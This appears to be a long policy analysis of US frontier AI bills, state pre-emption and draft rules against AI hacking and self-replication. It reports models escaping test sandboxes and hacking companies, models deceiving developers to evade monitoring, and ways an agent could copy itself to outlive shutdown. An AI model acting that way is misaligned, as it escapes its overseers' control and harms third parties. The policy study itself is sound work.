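Under the September 2023 framework, companies that build advanced general-purpose models, or models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition, would have to register with an independent body and hold a licence. To qualify, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting incidents. The body could audit applicants, and strict conflict-of-interest rules would apply to its staff. These conditions concern how a company works, so the body would not necessarily judge each model before its release.

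Their later bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, would give the Secretary of Energy 90 days to set up a programme that tests advanced systems. Developers would have to take part and, on request, hand over a model's code, training data and weights. Anyone who refused could not deploy the model and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. The bill counts publishing a model's weights as deployment, so the duty would cover open-weight models.

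The bill covered in Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* would require the department to "offer" tests and give developers a formal report on the results, but it sets no standard that a model must meet. A developer that cooperates fully and gets an alarming report may still release the model. The bill also does not state that testing must finish before release, although the Secretary could probably delay a release by asking for more material. These provisions are looser than the duty the article describes, which is to submit models for government testing before they reach the market.

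The programme is mainly meant to collect evidence for a later law. Within 360 days of enactment, the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight, which might include licences, certification or a new agency. The department would also have to prepare options for preventing or managing superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), and the bill names nationalisation as one of them. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

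Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns that advanced AI could cause human extinction, welcome this plan. MIRI's *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* praises the senators for taking superintelligence seriously. The plan also answers the objection that a licensing body needs an agreed standard of safety, since officials would learn to measure the risks before Congress decided whether to require a licence. But developers could keep releasing models whatever the tests found. The bill had made no progress by June 2026 beyond its referral to the Commerce Committee in September 2025, according to Legisletter's *S. 2938*.

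### Who runs the FRONTIER Act, and whom it covers

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Obernolte's office. The bill grew out of the Great American AI Act, a draft they published in June. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors.

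The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write most of the rules and license the assessors. The Secretary of Commerce would choose this person without the Senate approval that the department's other under secretaries need, so the post would lack one of the few checks on presidential control that remain after *Trump v. Slaughter*. The Secretary would also keep the most drastic power, suspending a model by emergency order, and could use it against the Under Secretary's advice.

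The bill gives few details about the Under Secretary's staff. Developers would pay a fee, but only to cover the cost of running a register. Congress would have to pay for everything else through the annual budget, including the experts who decide whether a private assessor's methods are sound.

A frontier model, under the bill, is a general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. The count includes later training that the developer adds to an earlier model. Duties then increase with the developer's size, which the bill measures over the previous three years, counting affiliated companies:

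| Level | Revenue over three years | AI development spending over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | No minimum | Report on each new model at or before release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an auditor every year to check that it does; register; report on risks from internal use, normally every three months |
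| Very large frontier developer | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed assessor to judge whether its safety measures are adequate |

Each level also carries the duties of the levels above it in the table. A company must pass both financial tests to reach a level, so a start-up that raised $20 billion and spent it all on training, but sold nothing, would not count even as a large developer. It would have to report serious incidents, and the Secretary could suspend its model, but it would not need a safety framework or an auditor. The revenue test protects firms that cannot afford compliance, but a company that can spend $10 billion on AI has little need for that protection.

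The bill also lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. Raising them would make sense if large training runs became routine and harmless. But developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, and if a dangerous model were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

### How verification would work

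Very large developers would have to hire an independent verification organisation, a private body licensed by the government to assess how they manage risk. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write the licensing rules through ordinary public notice and comment. That is a tight deadline, since federal auditors found that other agencies' rules took an average of four years.

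An applicant for a licence must submit a plan that sets out the tests and methods it would use, how it would recommend corrections and check that the developer had made them, how it would keep its methods current, and what qualifications its staff have. The Under Secretary may grant the licence only after finding that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan is adequate. Panels of experts on particular risks can advise on the decision.

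Developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire an assessor, so the duty would never start if the Under Secretary licensed no one. Even if the Under Secretary met every deadline and licensed an organisation on the day the rules appeared, a developer could wait about a year and a half after enactment before its first assessment began.

The assessor then examines the developer's internal use of its models as well as the models it has released. The assessor can ask for unredacted records and for access to systems and staff, though the developer may impose reasonable security rules to protect its secrets. The assessor must decide whether the developer has reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as precautions good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk is, roughly, the risk of a single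 incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or destroys over $1 billion of property.

At least every six months, the assessor sends a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The report lists weaknesses and recommends corrections, and a senior member of the organisation certifies that it is accurate. If new information undermines an earlier finding, the assessor has seven days to send a supplementary report. The Under Secretary can also order an extra assessment at any time, for instance after a serious incident or to check another assessor's findings.

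The developer has 14 days to tell the assessor in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommendations. The assessor then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of the original report, the developer must send the opinion and a summary of the findings to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. A developer that fails to take these steps faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day.

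This part of the bill does not order the developer to carry out the corrections. A company could reply that it intended to do very little, receive a damning opinion, send it to the Under Secretary on time and still avoid the penalty. The bill tells the Under Secretary to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory, but it does not specify the circumstances, and its list of violations that carry a penalty does not mention breaking those rules. If the assessor finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours for a possible emergency order.

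The Under Secretary must also revoke an assessor's licence if the assessor departs seriously from its plan, loses its independence or relies on obsolete methods. The same applies if a model it verified turns out to have inadequate safeguards. Assessors have a good reason to document any weakness they find, because an assessor can keep its licence by showing that it had reported the weakness and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

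### Why this is audit and not approval

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer decides whether to release a model, without the kind of approval the FDA requires for new drugs. The developer's published framework only has to explain how it makes that decision. The developer must publish a report on the model's risks by the day of release, but nobody has to accept the report first. The assessor visits on its own schedule and may find a problem months after customers have started using the model.

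In these reports, the assessor mainly judges a company's procedures and how well it deals with the risks it has found, whereas approval would concern one model. A company with excellent procedures can still train a model that behaves in ways no one expected.

The bill has one condition that resembles a licence. Large developers may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless they have filed a current statement with the Under Secretary. But the statement covers only names, addresses, owners and contacts, and officials cannot reject it on safety grounds.

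Audits have an advantage over approval because developers change their models often. An official who had to approve each change would either delay them all or stop reading carefully. An assessment every six months, with continuing access, can keep track of those changes and also cover models before their release. However, Russell's pre-market duty puts the burden of proof on the developer, while the FRONTIER Act moves most of it back to the government. The government can stop a model only if it shows an imminent catastrophic risk, so a developer that cannot demonstrate safety may otherwise continue to sell.

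### Private assessors

The best argument for private assessors is that they can charge clients enough to compete with AI companies for engineers, which a government agency cannot easily do. In *Regulatory Markets* (2023), Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark proposed a general version of this arrangement, in which governments set the outcomes they want and licensed private regulators compete to find good ways to achieve them. Competition might improve the tests faster than an agency could through formal rule-making. Clark co-founded Anthropic, one of the companies such regulators would oversee.

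The arrangement could fail because the developer chooses and pays the assessor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this problem in an experiment with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Plants there normally hired their own pollution auditors, who tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a random group of plants, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then polluted less.

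The FRONTIER Act adopts only part of that remedy. The Under Secretary can have findings checked, much as the researchers did, and must write rules on conflicts of interest. But the developer still picks its assessor, and the bill creates no central fund. It bars developers from tying payment for the yearly compliance audit to its result, but leaves the Under Secretary to write the corresponding rule for the more important assessments. Congress could fix this fairly cheaply by having the Under Secretary assign assessors and collect their fees from developers.

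A small market would make the problem worse. Probably fewer than ten companies would count as very large developers, so an assessor that lost one client might lose a large part of its income. The bill seems to allow for some difficulty, since it would require the Government Accountability Office to report every year on how many assessors there are and how independent they remain.

Another objection is that assessors would have to decide whether a model's benefits outweigh a small chance of mass death. That is partly a political question, and a private firm has no particular authority to answer it. Russell's list avoids this problem because its rules are absolute. A model that breaks into other computers would fail no matter how useful it was.

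The bill also protects assessors from lawsuits after a catastrophe, unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Without some protection, insurers might refuse to cover any firm in this business. But this protection also means that the threat of losing a licence must provide most of the discipline that liability provides for other professionals.

A new agency could employ the assessors directly, but it would then face the staffing problem that private firms are meant to solve. It looks more practical to have private firms do most of the testing and employ enough government engineers to repeat a sample of it. The FRONTIER Act permits this but does not fund it.

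### Proposals that would hold models back

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency exists to protect the public. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that the bill's definition of superintelligence includes the ability to keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

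The Sanders-Casar bill differs from the FRONTIER Act most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, if a president left the Under Secretary's post empty, companies could keep releasing models without assessors. Inaction under the Sanders-Casar bill would prolong the pause, so AI companies would have a strong interest in getting an agency established. But people who want the pause to last would have a reason to obstruct the agency, and the pause would stop useful research as well as dangerous research.

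Pramila Jayapal, a Democratic representative from Washington state, has proposed a scheme closer to Russell's. Under the framework she published in October, a new National AI Charter Authority would issue charters to AI companies, and high-risk systems would need federal approval before release. Companies worth $1 billion or more would need a charter from Congress, and every charter would come up for renewal after ten years. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) points out that the framework does not define an "AI company". Companies would also have to bargain with unions and could not own both AI systems and the infrastructure behind them. These requirements go well beyond safety and would probably lose the framework votes among members who support only the approval requirement.

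Anthropic has also moved towards approval. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describes a draft bill that the company shared privately with members of Congress. Evaluators registered with the Department of Commerce would review each large developer, and the department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge. On 30 November, Amodei published an outline that goes further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*, it includes independent safety tests, government authority to block models that officials consider unsafe, and a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before developers could use a powerful new model to build its successor. Casar answered that slowing development was not enough. The worry that large companies would capture the regulator applies to Anthropic's proposals too, even if Amodei's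 reasons are sincere.

### What would happen to state law

Congress can override state laws on a subject it regulates, which lawyers call pre-emption. A federal law may set a ceiling, which stops states from demanding more, or a floor, which lets them be stricter. Disagreement over this choice has delayed the FRONTIER Act as much as anything in its verification system.

Several states have already passed AI safety laws. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, according to Tam's *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*. Connecticut's narrower law protects whistleblowers and requires internal channels for reporting risks. California and Illinois have binding rules on subjects that federal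 policy still leaves to voluntary agreements.

The June draft would have overridden state rules for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet for frontier AI safety but judged that its sweeping pre-emption would make it do more harm than good. The July bill's override has no end date but covers only three areas: telling the public or a state about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in those areas. They would keep their general laws, rules for people who use AI, protections for children and control over what state governments buy.

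It is unclear whether "new" would spare duties that California already imposes, and under *Loper Bright* a judge would decide that without deferring to the Under Secretary. A state law that banned self-copying by models might survive, because it would fall outside the three areas of disclosure, audits and reporting. The bill would then let states ban the behaviour itself but not check how developers manage risk.

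Technology companies want one national rule because they sell the same model everywhere. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, their trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. It estimates that pre-emption would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly because faster adoption of AI would raise tax revenue. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure depends on the group's assumptions. Conflicting rules do impose costs, but few of those 131 laws concern frontier models, and a company that writes a safety framework for California can use most of it in New York.

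Opponents fear that Congress would replace state rules that work with federal rules that officials may not enforce. In June, 203 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze, warning that companies would use it to get state measures struck down in court. One signer was Doug Fiefia, a Utah Republican whose own frontier AI bill had failed after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation called the July bill an improvement but objected that it still pre-empts some state law and gives whistleblowers no way to report violations.

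A state attorney general who opts in could still sue under the FRONTIER Act and receive some of the confidential reports. This would matter if the administration refused to enforce the law, although a federal lawsuit over the same violation would put the state's case on hold.

### The position in early December 2026

Trahan released a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. The revision would make the federal law a floor instead of a ceiling, so state laws would stay in force wherever they protected people better. Lau and colleagues report that it would also widen incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when developers use AI systems to help build new models with little human involvement. By the end of the month, Obernolte had not accepted the changes and Trahan had not published any bill text. Under the revision, somebody would have to decide whether a state law is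 "more protective" when it is stricter on audits, say, but weaker on reporting, a difficulty raised in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

On the same day, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. Their bill would require safety frameworks and incident reports, set civil penalties for violations, and create an emergency power to stop dangerous models. Jacobs called it "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy said it would leave room for Utah's own safeguards. Maloy also wants companies to show that they have "done their homework" before systems go into wide use, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). That could mean anything from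 publishing a report to passing a test. The sponsors are still asking experts for comments on the text. Senator Mark Warner has proposed a different bill with the same short name, under which the National Institute of Standards and Technology would lead a process for testing models.

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat who will join his party's House leadership in January, is drafting another bill on testing, audits and disclosure. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026) reports that he too rejects a federal ceiling. His separate AI Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security shutdown powers.

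The choice of department affects which members of Congress will control the law. The House Homeland Security Committee has Lieu's shutdown bill, while the FRONTIER Act would send the yearly reports on private assessors to the Energy and Commerce Committee, on which Trahan sits. Hakeem Jeffries, who is due to become Speaker in January, said in October that he might create a select panel on AI. Lau and colleagues cite a Semafor report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against the panel to protect their own jurisdiction. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen had supported a joint committee of both chambers, but he lost the Democratic leadership election on 1 December to Chuck Schumer, who has not taken a position. A single panel could compare the rival designs, but a House select committee can usually send bills to a vote only if the House gives it that power.

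All pending bills lapse when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Senate rules will then require 60 votes to end debate on most bills, four more than the Democrats have. Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast on global problems, thinks an AI bill could probably get those votes. If every member votes, overriding a veto would take 67 senators and 290 representatives, so Democrats would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin expects that a bill weak enough to win that many Republicans might not be especially useful. He sees better prospects for narrower measures such as incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which Congress could pass without deciding where in government to put a regulator.

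## Writing the list of prohibited behaviours

The rest of Russell's proposal depends on a list of things that no AI system may do, because a regulator cannot remove a system for prohibited behaviour until someone has defined that behaviour. Most of the bills in Congress leave this list out. Writing it is harder than Russell's examples suggest. A rule against "breaking into computers", for instance, has to deal with hired security testers, borrowed passwords and models that attack a real company because a test was badly configured. Drafters could probably write enforceable rules for two or three behaviours now, but they would struggle with most of the others that people have proposed.

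### Behaviours and uses

A prohibited use is a purpose for which people may not use an AI system, while a prohibited behaviour is something the system itself must not do, no matter who asks. The World Economic Forum article *AI red lines* (March 2025), by Russell and eight other members of the forum's council on AI, uses surveillance to illustrate the difference. A law that restricts how people use AI to analyse video regulates a use. A rule about behaviour would forbid an AI assistant from spying on someone through a webcam, even if spying helped it carry out a legitimate request.

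Enforcement will probably differ too. Governments usually punish people after they misuse something, but they can also require a manufacturer to design a product so that it does not misbehave. Representative Brad Sherman, a California Democrat, has written a bill about AI's behaviour alone. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act* concentrates on the possibility that AI becomes a "creature" with its own objectives, and sets aside AI as a tool people use.

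The best-known list of prohibited uses is Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has banned eight practices since 2 February 2025. Two of the bans cover AI that manipulates people, or exploits their age, disability or poverty, in ways likely to cause significant harm. Others forbid social scoring, predicting from profiling alone that someone will commit a crime, and building face databases by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras. Employers and schools may not use AI to read emotions, and nobody may use it to infer traits such as race or sexual orientation from biometric data. The police may not use live facial recognition in public places, except for purposes such as finding a missing person or preventing a terrorist attack. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

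Most of these bans depend on purpose or setting. Software that reads emotions from faces is illegal in a classroom, unless it serves a medical or safety purpose, but a market researcher may use it under certain conditions. The software does the same thing in both places, so an engineer cannot make it comply by changing how it behaves. Article 5 also does not forbid a model from copying itself to another server or breaking into a hospital's network, although other parts of the Act require developers of the most capable models to manage such risks.

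Two more bans apply from 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates intimate images of real people without their consent, and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. The EU added them through the Digital Omnibus, an amending law that entered into force in July. They come closer to Russell's idea, because a general image generator can produce such images for any user who asks, and the bans would achieve little unless developers prevented this.

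Even a list of prohibited uses needs a great deal of explanation. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 5 of the EU AI Act are about 140 pages long, and they came out two days after the bans took effect.

### The candidates

In his 2023 testimony, Russell listed self-replication, hacking and defamation, and also wrote that systems that give guidance on biological and chemical weapons "cannot be allowed to remain in the market". He suggested a rule against revealing secrets that had ended up in the training data by accident, and he wanted people to have an absolute right to know whether they are dealing with a machine.

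The World Economic Forum article has nine candidates, which the authors explored without recommending any of them for legislation. They also proposed three criteria. A red line should be clear, meaning that the behaviour is well defined and measurable. It should forbid something obviously unacceptable, so that a violation causes severe harm and plainly offends society's norms. It should also be universal, which means that it applies in the same way across contexts, countries and times. The candidates do very unevenly:

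| Candidate | Clear? | Obviously unacceptable? | Universal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-replication | Yes, if the rule excludes routine copying | Mostly; a copy does no harm by itself but may escape control | Yes |
| Breaking into computers | Yes, if the rule defines permission | Yes | Mostly; some states let their intelligence agencies do it |
| Advising on weapons of mass destruction | No; the same answer helps one user and not another | Yes | Mostly |
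| Physically attacking people | Mostly | Yes | No; armies may want an exception |
| Impersonating a human | Mostly; fiction and role-play are difficult | Not always | No; some settings make it harmless |
| Defaming real people | No; the law has many grey areas | Sometimes | No; the law differs between countries |
| Unauthorised surveillance | No; much depends on what is "improper" | Sometimes | No; rules for parents and employers differ |
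| Disclosing private information | Partly | Sometimes | No; privacy law differs between countries |
| Discrimination | No; people disagree about what counts | Often | No; protected groups differ |

The authors concede that weapons advice, defamation and discrimination are hard to define. Whether an answer counts as effective weapons advice depends on what the user already knows and intends. An explanation of how to grow a bacterium may help a biology student with homework, or it may give someone else the last step they needed to make a weapon. A drafter could exempt information that is already public, as the FRONTIER Act does in its definition of catastrophic risk. But much of a model's usefulness comes from collecting public information and correcting the user's mistakes, so the exemption might also cover much of the dangerous help.

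Defamation poses a further problem in the United States, where an output that Russell considered grounds for removal was not defamation in law. One of his examples was a radio host who sued OpenAI after ChatGPT falsely connected him with embezzlement. A Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in 2025, partly because a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have taken the output as fact. The First Amendment is also a much greater obstacle to rules about what a system may say than to a rule against hacking.

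Discrimination is better treated as a prohibited use, since agencies that oversee lending or employment already define it for their own fields. The rule against impersonation could work if it only prohibited a system from denying that it is a machine when someone sincerely asks.

The ban on breaking into computers has the strongest case for meeting all three criteria. More than 75 countries have joined the Budapest Convention on Cybercrime, which requires them to make intentional unauthorised access a crime. The ban on self-replication comes next, though its drafters would have no comparable body of legal definitions to borrow.

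### International lists

A year before the World Economic Forum article, Chinese and Western scientists had agreed on a shorter list through the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings. Their statement, published in Beijing in March 2024, was signed by Russell, Bengio and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao, among others. It set five red lines: AI systems should not copy or improve themselves without human approval and help, unduly increase their own power, substantially help anyone to design weapons of mass destruction, autonomously carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks, or consistently mislead their designers and regulators about any of these dangers.

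The Beijing list would be hard to enforce as written. Several of its lines concern what a system "should be able to" do, so a system could break them by having an ability it has never used. The line on power depends on the word "unduly", which a regulator would have to interpret. The line on cyberattacks covers only those that cause serious financial loss or equivalent harm, so it would leave out a break-in that damaged nothing. However, the list does include deception of regulators, which is missing from the World Economic Forum's nine candidates. A regulator will have trouble enforcing any of the other rules if a system can deceive it.

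The scientists repeated the call for red lines in Shanghai in July 2025. Two months later, organisers launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines during the United Nations General Assembly. More than 200 prominent signatories, including Russell, urged governments to agree on red lines, with "robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. They gave examples but left governments to decide what the red lines should be.

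Governments had not reached such an agreement by the start of December 2026. At the General Assembly that September, Trump repeated his opposition to a "globalist scheme to control" AI, as Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reported. The nearest American equivalent, the clause on hacking in the White House accord, is voluntary.

### A rule against breaking into computers

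A first draft of one rule might read:

> An AI system must not get past, or try to get past, an access control to enter, change or disrupt a computer or an account unless the person entitled to control that computer or account has agreed in advance. An instruction from anyone else does not count as agreement. Agreement to security testing covers only the computers, methods and dates it names.

The act here is getting past an access control, such as a password, a firewall or the barrier around a test environment. American hacking law offers a precedent in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), which involved a police sergeant who took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the hacking statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his reason was improper. It compared the question of access to whether a gate is up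 or down. Drafters of a rule for AI systems would also do better to focus on access than on motive, because a log can record which controls a model got past, but nobody can reliably read a motive from its weights.

Permission has to come from whoever controls the target. A user can't authorise a model to read a rival's email, so the system must refuse that instruction. The draft also applies regardless of what the developer intended. That suits an order that takes a product off sale, since a car with faulty brakes needs a recall whatever its maker intended. A fine or a prison sentence should probably also require that a person was at fault.

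The last sentence of the draft protects penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their systems and report the weaknesses. These testers normally work under a written agreement that lists the machines they may attack, so they would have to change little to qualify for the exception.

Several incidents from 2026 make good hard cases for the draft. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI*, OpenAI disclosed in July that models under test had broken out of an isolated environment, reached the internet and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The draft prohibits both the escape, because OpenAI controlled the test environment and had not agreed to it, and the attack, because Hugging Face had not agreed to it. If OpenAI had set up the test to find out whether the models could escape, the draft would have permitted the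 escape but not the attack on Hugging Face.

A model from Meta is harder to judge. A mistake in a test's setup gave it internet access, and it hacked another company. Going online broke no rule, because no control blocked it, but the hack did. Meta might reply that the model had no way to tell whether the company was real or simulated. An exception for honest mistakes would be fairer to Meta, but every developer would claim it, and the regulator would have to decide what a neural network had taken to be true. It seems better to record a violation and consider the developer's explanation when deciding how to respond.

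Forged permission is harder to handle. Suppose a user claims to own a server, produces a convincing letter, and has a model attack it. The strict draft counts this as a violation by the system, so a competitor could stage one. If the draft excused any permission that looked genuine, a criminal could get around the prohibition with a good forgery. The rule could instead require the provider to check customers and their targets before letting them use a model for security testing. Only a provider that had made proper checks, rather than relying on the letter, would have a defence.

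The draft also causes problems for ordinary software. Many people give a budgeting app the password to their bank account. The draft allows this if the account holder has the right to agree to it, but some banks would say that only the bank can. An assistant that finds a colleague's password in a shared document and uses it to fetch an invoice has broken the rule, even though doing so took no technical skill. A model that solves a CAPTCHA so that its user can buy a concert ticket has broken it too, because it got past an access control without the website's agreement. Few people would want to take a product off the market for that, so the regulator would have to exempt CAPTCHAs or limit the rule to controls that protect private data or the operation of a system.

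The draft also doesn't cover a model that writes an attack program which a person then runs, because only the person breaks in. Criminal law can deal with the person. A ban on writing such programs would cover the model too, but it would also stop security engineers from using AI to test their own defences.

### A rule against self-replication

The World Economic Forum article would forbid AI systems to "autonomously create copies of themselves". The word "autonomously" weakens the rule, because a system could then copy itself whenever someone told it to, although the authors define a prohibited behaviour as one that no human request can excuse. Without the word, the rule would forbid things that computers do all day. Hosted services start extra copies of a model when more customers arrive, engineers keep backups, and people download open-weight models by the million. So the draft has to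 depend on permission again:

> An AI system must not put a working copy of itself on a computer, or start one running, beyond the limits set by the company that operates the system and the person entitled to control that computer.

Automatic copying in a data centre complies with the rule because it stays within limits set by the operator. A model that starts a second copy to finish a user's task sooner breaks the rule if the operator allows only one. A model that copies itself to a stranger's server breaks the rule even if its user ordered it to.

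The meaning of "itself" is less clear. Many AI agents consist of a model on the developer's servers and a small, separate program that stores the agent's instructions and memory. An agent could copy that program to another machine and keep running there, using the same model over the internet, without moving any weights. The draft should count this as a copy, because switching off the original program would not stop the agent. A model could also train a new model to imitate it. The new model's weights would be different, so a lawyer could argue that nothing had been copied. The Beijing statement covers this by including new systems of similar or greater ability, but that wording would also cover much of the ordinary work developers now give their models, unless a person had approved it.

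### Behaviours, harms and capabilities

Congress could also base its rules on the damage AI does or on what a system can do. The pending bills mostly take these two approaches.

The FRONTIER Act is mainly about harm. Its definition of catastrophic risk requires a possible death toll or financial loss above the bill's thresholds from a single incident. The incident must involve a model doing one of the following: helping with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon in a way that is not publicly available; acting without meaningful human oversight, either in a cyberattack or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evading the control of its developer or user.

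By borrowing from criminal law, the drafters avoid having to define theft again. But theft and murder depend on a person's state of mind, and the bill does not explain how to find the equivalent in a model. The threshold is a larger weakness. A model that broke into fifty companies and did $10 million of damage at each would fall below it. So would a model that copied itself to a foreign server and then did nothing, even though a regulator would want to act on such a warning.

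The bill's separate definition of a critical safety incident, which a developer must report, covers some of these cases. It includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its own developer to get round controls or monitoring. The bill's definitions do not explain "loss of control" or "cyberattack". The clause on deception is perhaps the most careful description of a behaviour in any of the main bills, because it identifies the victim and the purpose and excludes tests designed to provoke deception. The deception must also show a materially higher catastrophic risk, which the developer would normally be the first to judge. Such deception triggers a duty to report, but the definition itself does not forbid it. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill is similar. MIRI notes that it directs officials to evaluate systems for loss of control and scheming, but evaluating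 a behaviour is different from banning it.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act defines what it bans by capability, and its sponsors have had trouble with the definition. Sanders and Casar's first summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, described superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range" of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. That arguably described models already on sale. By 23 September, the definition required a system to exceed human performance across "most domains", according to Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence*. Both versions also covered any system capable of disempowering humanity.

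The bill also covers less powerful systems. Roll Call describes a ban on AI with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the capacity to help design weapons of mass destruction, deceive humans or modify its own functions. Crowell & Moring instead says the definition of superintelligence itself includes the ability to speed up AI research and to enter secured systems without authorisation. The difference matters to developers because, under the sponsors' summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of a dangerous capability but the destruction of a superintelligence.

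A capability rule can forbid a system that has never misbehaved. Nearly any chatbot can deceive a human by writing a convincing lie, and any model that is good at finding security flaws could use them to break in. A capability rule can also miss a weaker model that does real damage because somebody connected it to a power station. The great advantage of a capability rule is that it can apply before a system does any harm. A system able to overthrow a government might break a behavioural rule only once, and a removal order would then come too late.

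Precise wording matters more when a violation can lead to prison. Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that the Sanders-Casar bill sets prison terms of up to 20 years for certain people who recklessly violate it. American courts can strike down a criminal law so vague that ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, and the phrase "most domains" would be open to that challenge.

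A statute could use all three methods, with capability as the test for which systems a regulator examines, harm as the test for which incidents a company reports, and a short list of behaviours as the test for when a system has to leave the market.

### Vague or trivial

Critics of red lines argue that each one is either too vague to enforce or too narrow to matter. Readers made both complaints under a post by the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus about the Global Call, which he had signed. One asked where the draft was, and took the signatories' failure to write the lines down as proof that nobody could. Another proposed that no AI agent should act in a critical situation without human supervision, and was sure that lawyers could write this line precisely. Someone then asked about Waymo's self-driving taxis, which make serious decisions almost continuously. The proposer replied that such cars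 might be justified if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, which turned his line into a general test of whether a system does more good than harm.

That exchange fairly represents what happens to broad rules. It doesn't show that the same would happen to every rule, and people have written lists, including the one from Beijing. Some vague words also work in law. Congress banned "unfair" business practices without defining them exactly, and the FTC, the courts and later Congress itself gave the word a usable meaning. But that took decades, and a company that could lose its main product overnight needs to know the rule beforehand.

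The complaint about triviality has been weaker since the summer of 2026, when OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each acknowledged that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. A clear ban on hacking by AI systems would have applied to all three, though before then it might have looked like a precaution against something that hardly ever happened.

Another of Marcus's readers thought a ban on self-replication would be clear enough and worth having, even though it would cover only a small part of the total risk. Russell similarly called his requirements necessary but not sufficient. The objection still holds in part, because the clear rules leave out some of the worst dangers. Nobody has a good definition of a system that gradually manipulates public opinion or gathers influence over a company's decisions. Enforcing a short list well might also give the public more confidence in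 the remaining systems than the list could justify.

A clear rule can still be hard to enforce if nobody outside the company sees the violation. The victim of a computer break-in may have logs of it, but when a model deceives its developer during internal use, the regulator depends on the developer to notice and report it. Tests before release could find some of these cases, at least for behaviours that testers know how to provoke.

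### Who would update the list

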